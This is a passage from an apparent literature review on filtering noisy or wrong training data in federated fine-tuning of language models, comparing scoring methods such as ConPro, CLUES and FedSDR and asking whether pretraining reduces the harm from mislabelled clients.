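ConPro is closely related to IRA. It divides the average log-probability of the answer given the question by that of the answer alone. Both numbers are negative, so a low ratio means a good match, although the paper describes removing examples with low scores. The server sets the threshold at the average score of ten trusted examples, and every client applies it.

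The harm was 9 points when the faults were evenly spread but only 2 when some clients had many more than others. This is the same direction as in the image results, where the same number of bad examples did less damage when concentrated on fewer clients. But the table has no error margins, and the other measures showed little or no gain from filtering when the faults were evenly spread. ConPro raised GPT-4's rating of the answers only from 0.411 to 0.420, and a model trained to imitate human ratings scored the filtered version slightly lower than the unfiltered one.

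Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CLUES*, use gradients instead of probabilities. If a training step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, the loss on a trusted example $z'$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$$

Training on an example whose gradient points the same way as those of the trusted examples lowers the loss on the trusted examples. The client adds up the dot products of these gradients over the course of training and drops examples with a low total. This tests whether an example is useful, not just whether it matches its question, but it requires trusted examples that cover every client's field. On real conversations with chatbots, Du and colleagues found that selecting data with DataInf, another gradient method, gave a slightly worse model than using all the data (4.44 against 4.48 on a ten-point scale).

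### Fluent answers that are false

A false statement can pass all the probability tests. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" makes the answer "Sydney" much easier to predict, so the example gets a good IRA score. These experiments did not include plausible, relevant and complete answers that were wrong, although this is probably the most likely fault in a careless client's data. A client whose staff all share a misconception would have many such answers.

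*FedSDR* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that having the model rewrite clients' texts in its own words makes them more alike and improves joint training, but can add invented facts and repetition. Each client therefore trains one adapter on the rewritten text and another on the original, and shares only the second. This protects against errors that the model introduces, but not against errors already in the original text.

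### Does pretraining make bad clients less harmful?

Tuning a small adapter may limit the harm from poor-quality text, because the frozen weights keep what the model learned before tuning and the adapter has less room to memorise wrong answers than a whole network does.

With half of the answers swapped, LLaMA-2 lost 7 points on PubMedQA, whereas an image network lost 39 when Scott and colleagues gave wrong labels to about half of their CIFAR-10 images. Part of this gap may arise because a swapped medical answer is often still partly right. PubMedQA answers end in a decision such as "yes" or "no", and in the example that Du and colleagues print, both answers end in "yes", so swapping them leaves both decisions correct. On AQUA-RAT, whose questions have five options, the model fell to 20.5%, about what guessing would give.

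Neither group's main results include the model before tuning, so it is unclear whether training on half-swapped data helped or hurt. The training improved LLaMA-2 if the untuned model would have scored 60% on PubMedQA, but made it worse if it would have scored 72%. There is also no local-only baseline, and because the faults are spread evenly over all clients, there is no clean client whose loss could be measured. He and colleagues do measure that loss, and their pretrained model was not at all tolerant of faults when the clean clients shared a task. However, the model was tiny and had learned only to copy letters.

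The closest thing to a direct test of whether pretraining makes a federation more tolerant of wrong labels comes from images. When Amgain and colleagues gave FedAvg a pretrained start, it reached 75.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.37% for what appears to be the same method from a random start. On images of stained tissue, the figures were 90.67% and 89.32%. Pretraining clearly helped on CIFAR-10, but it might have helped just as much with correct labels. To test tolerance, researchers would also need runs with correct labels from both starting points, so that they could compare how far the scores drop when labels are wrong. A random start is not a useful comparison for language models, because 8,000 examples are too few to train one from scratch. Researchers would have to compare models with more and less pretraining, tuned by the same clean and corrupted clients.
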